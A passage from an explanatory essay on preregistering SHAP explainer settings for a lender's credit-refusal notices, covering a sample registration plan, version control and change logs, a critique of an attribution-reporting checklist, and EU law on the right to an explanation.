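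None of these proposals covers explainers, and there appears to be no established scheme for registering their settings. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require preregistration even for ordinary experiments.

### A plan for the lender

The lender can adapt these forms to its own notices. The plan below assumes that it uses SHAP and approves scores up to 2.0.

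| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and recipient | Tell declined applicants why they scored worse than people who only just passed. |
| Reference group | Everyone approved in the 12 months before the plan's date with a score from 1.9 to 2.0, in their actual proportions. |
| Absent features | Take the values from each reference record in turn and average the shares. Do not use the conditional method. |
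| Sample rule | Score every subset of features and every reference record. If there are more than 5,000 records, draw 5,000 with a seed that the auditor supplies. |
| Width rule | SHAP needs no kernel width. For advice about utilisation, run the model at the level the applicant proposes. |
| Admissible set | Four configurations: score bands of 1.9–2.0 and 1.8–2.0, each over 12 and 24 months. |
| Stable reason | Call a feature the leading reason only if it has the largest share in all four configurations. |
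| Conflicting reasons | List the features that lead in any configuration as main reasons, without ranking them. |
| Changes | Only the credit-risk committee may change the plan, and nobody who writes notices or handles complaints may sit on it. Each change gets a dated log entry and applies only to later refusals. |
| Earlier trials | List every configuration already run on past applicants. |

To see how the plan works, treat everyone in the reference group as being exactly at the cutoff. They are then like the two borderline people described earlier. Compared with those who have a clean record but have drawn all their credit, the declined applicant's shares are −0.7 for utilisation and 3.7 for the missed payment. Compared with light borrowers who have missed a payment, they are 3.0 and 0. If a fraction p of the group has a missed payment, the missed payment's average share exceeds utilisation's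 by

$$3.7(1-p)-\bigl[3.0p-0.7(1-p)\bigr]=4.4-7.4p$$

The missed payment is therefore the leading reason if p is below about 59 per cent. If p ranges from 45 to 53 per cent across the four configurations, the notice can name the missed payment as the leading reason. If p ranges from 52 to 63 per cent, the leading reason depends on the configuration, and the notice has to list both reasons.

The rule for handling conflicting reasons is easy to forget. Without it, a lender whose four configurations disagree could average their results or take a vote, whichever gave the answer it preferred. Vaccaro similarly recommends registering the whole set of robustness checks and the rule for combining their results, then reporting every result.

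### One-off studies and deployed systems

A researcher who wants to explain a single model can register a plan, run it, and report any departures from it. The main difficulty is that the data often exist beforehand and the researcher may already have worked with them. In such cases, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest confirming the finding on newly collected data.

A deployed explainer has an advantage because the lender can fix one configuration before most of the applicants who will receive explanations have applied. But the system keeps changing as the lender retrains its model, updates its software and adds newly approved customers to the reference group. A plan that recorded only the settings the lender had altered would not have covered the SHAP library's change to its default rule for dropping minor features.

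The lender should keep everything that affects a notice under version control, using software that stores each version of a file and records who changed it. This includes the model, the explainer's code and library versions, every setting, the random seeds and a copy of the reference records. Each notice should carry the number of the version that produced it. If an applicant complains two years later, the lender can reproduce the original explanation rather than generate a new one under the current settings.

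Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could register their plans by saving dated copies in a code repository. This is convenient, but whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history, including the dates. A lender can fix this by sending an auditor a cryptographic hash of each version on the day it takes effect. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The auditor can later confirm that the file is the original without having seen it in advance.

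Each entry in the change log should give the old and new settings, the reason for the change, its date and who approved it. It should also give the effect on a fixed set of past refusals, for example that the leading reason for refusal changed in 41 of 1,000 cases. The committee should approve the reason for the change before anyone measures this effect, because it could otherwise try several changes and keep the most convenient one.

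A log can also show gradual drift. Suppose the lender makes ten changes, each with a plausible reason, and every one shifts the notices from utilisation towards missed payments. If each change were equally likely to shift them either way, all ten would shift them the same way about once in 500 times. The auditor would still need to check whether the changes had a common cause, such as a steady change in who applies.

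Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to be less useful for deployed prediction models, because new data, such as unpaid loans, eventually show whether a model predicts badly. That reasoning doesn't apply to explanations, because no later event shows that a lender chose the wrong reference group.

### What the ten-item checklist can expose

Sarpong and Commey's survey ends with a reporting checklist for feature attributions, which they describe as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. They designed it to help readers reproduce and interpret an attribution, but some of its items would also help catch explanation shopping.

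| Item | What the author reports | Would it help expose shopping? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the model and the output explained | A little. Readers can try another output, such as log odds instead of probability. |
| R2 | what counts as a feature, and how the display alters the numbers | Yes, if the author regrouped features or removed the signs. |
| R3 | the baseline or reference data | Yes. Readers with access to the model can try others. |
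| R4 | the rule for missing features or for drawing altered copies | Yes, in the same way. |
| R5 | the path, or how the explainer samples subsets | Yes, if another path gives a different answer. |
| R6 | which axioms hold | No. SHAP satisfies the same axioms with any baseline. |
| R7 | sample count, seeds and variation between runs | Yes, for seeds. Large variation is a warning that one run may be a lucky draw. |
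| R8 | a sanity check | No. Convenient and inconvenient configurations can both pass. |
| R9 | at least one score for faithfulness and one for stability | No. The author can shop for the scores as well. |
| R10 | known failure modes | A little. The author admits a weakness but need not measure it. |

The most useful items are R3, R4 and R7, though R3 and R4 help only readers who can run the model. R9 could make a shopped explanation look better, because Sarpong and Commey list four types of faithfulness measure and three of stability, which gives an author twelve pairs to choose from. R4 covers how LIME draws its copies but doesn't name the kernel width, so anyone using LIME should add it.

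None of the ten items covers when the author chose the settings or how many other settings they tried. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the author doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. By that standard, a lender that tried 20 baselines and openly reported the most convenient one would have done nothing wrong.

Their worked example shows how much a complete report can leave out. It describes a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained with an exact version of SHAP for decision trees. The entry for R3 gives the training data as the reference distribution, with 1,000 reference records, but no reason for that choice. The entry for R7 states that there is no sampling error. The method calculates the shares exactly for those 1,000 records, but the records are themselves a sample unless they make up the whole training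 set.

The checklist would expose shopping for settings much better if it also required the date the author fixed the settings, the configurations the author had already tried, the results for the whole admissible set, and a link to the registered plan and its change log. An author could still hide earlier trials, but would have to lie about them instead of just leaving them out.

### What European law requires

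In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand to know about automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was good.

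The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

The judgment doesn't mention explainer settings. SHAP runs after the model has produced its score, so on a narrow reading its settings are not part of the procedure the company must explain. The case for disclosure is strongest for the reference group, because an applicant can't understand that a missed payment "added 2.5" without knowing the comparison. Applicants have much less need to know the seed or the sample count.

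A data protection authority might be able to obtain more, including the lender's plan and change log, but the judgment doesn't settle that. The GDPR gives these authorities access to all the information they need for their work. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which then decides what the applicant may see.

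The Court's suggestion about different data avoids most explainer settings, since the lender only has to change the applicant's record and run the model again. But the lender still chooses which changes to report, so its plan should fix those too. Otherwise, the lender could tell some applicants about their debts and others about their missed payments, depending on which suited it.

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the AI Act, lets a person demand an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

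It is less clear whether lenders already have to comply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. According to its official text, the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, so it appears to have applied since August. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that its credit model won't count as high-risk, and that Article 86 won't cover it, until December 2027.

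Article 86 doesn't mention explainer settings either. Depending on the reference group, a lender could call either the missed payment or utilisation a main element of the decision. The official comment on Regulation B in the United States is more specific than either European rule, because it at least names two acceptable comparison groups.

### Objections to planning ahead

Fixing a plan early can commit people to a choice they later regret. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial had registered a plan to replace missing values with the average. The student later thought the most common value would be better but kept to the plan, although the form's second stage has a space for reporting changes. A lender can also write rules for problems it foresees, such as extending the reference period to 36 months if fewer than 200 people fall in the score band. Vaccaro's template allows such staged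 plans if the researcher states the rules in advance. If the lender finds an outright error, it should correct it at once, log the correction and tell the applicants affected.

A plan can also be too vague. If the lender registers only "a typical approved customer with a clean record", it can still choose a reference with 20 or 60 per cent utilisation, and the two give very different shares. To test the wording, the lender can give the plan to two analysts who haven't seen any results and ask each to explain the same ten refusals. If their numbers differ for any reason other than random sampling, the plan isn't specific enough.

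It is harder to stop researchers from running private trials before they register a plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing stops a dishonest researcher from registering a finished study or several plans. Popular registration sites let authors keep plans private, so someone could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. The lender's auditor can prevent this by requiring every plan to be sent to the same place and numbering the plans in order.

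A lender can still run trials before registering anything. One of the students suggested automatic, time-stamped logs of each step in preparing the data and training the model. Similar logs for the explainer would record discarded runs, unless the lender ran them on a copy of the model on another computer. A better safeguard is to let someone with different interests, such as a consumer organisation, propose the reference group. Private trials would then be much less useful, because the lender would no longer control the most important setting.

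The burden depends on the use. In van Miltenburg and colleagues' experience, preregistration adds little work to research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite evidence that it can cause stress and make projects longer, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. A lender writes its plan once and uses it for thousands of refusals. Running four configurations for each refusal is a greater burden, taking about four times as much computation as running one. Developers looking for bugs in their own models don't need a registered plan, as long as they say that any results they later publish are exploratory.
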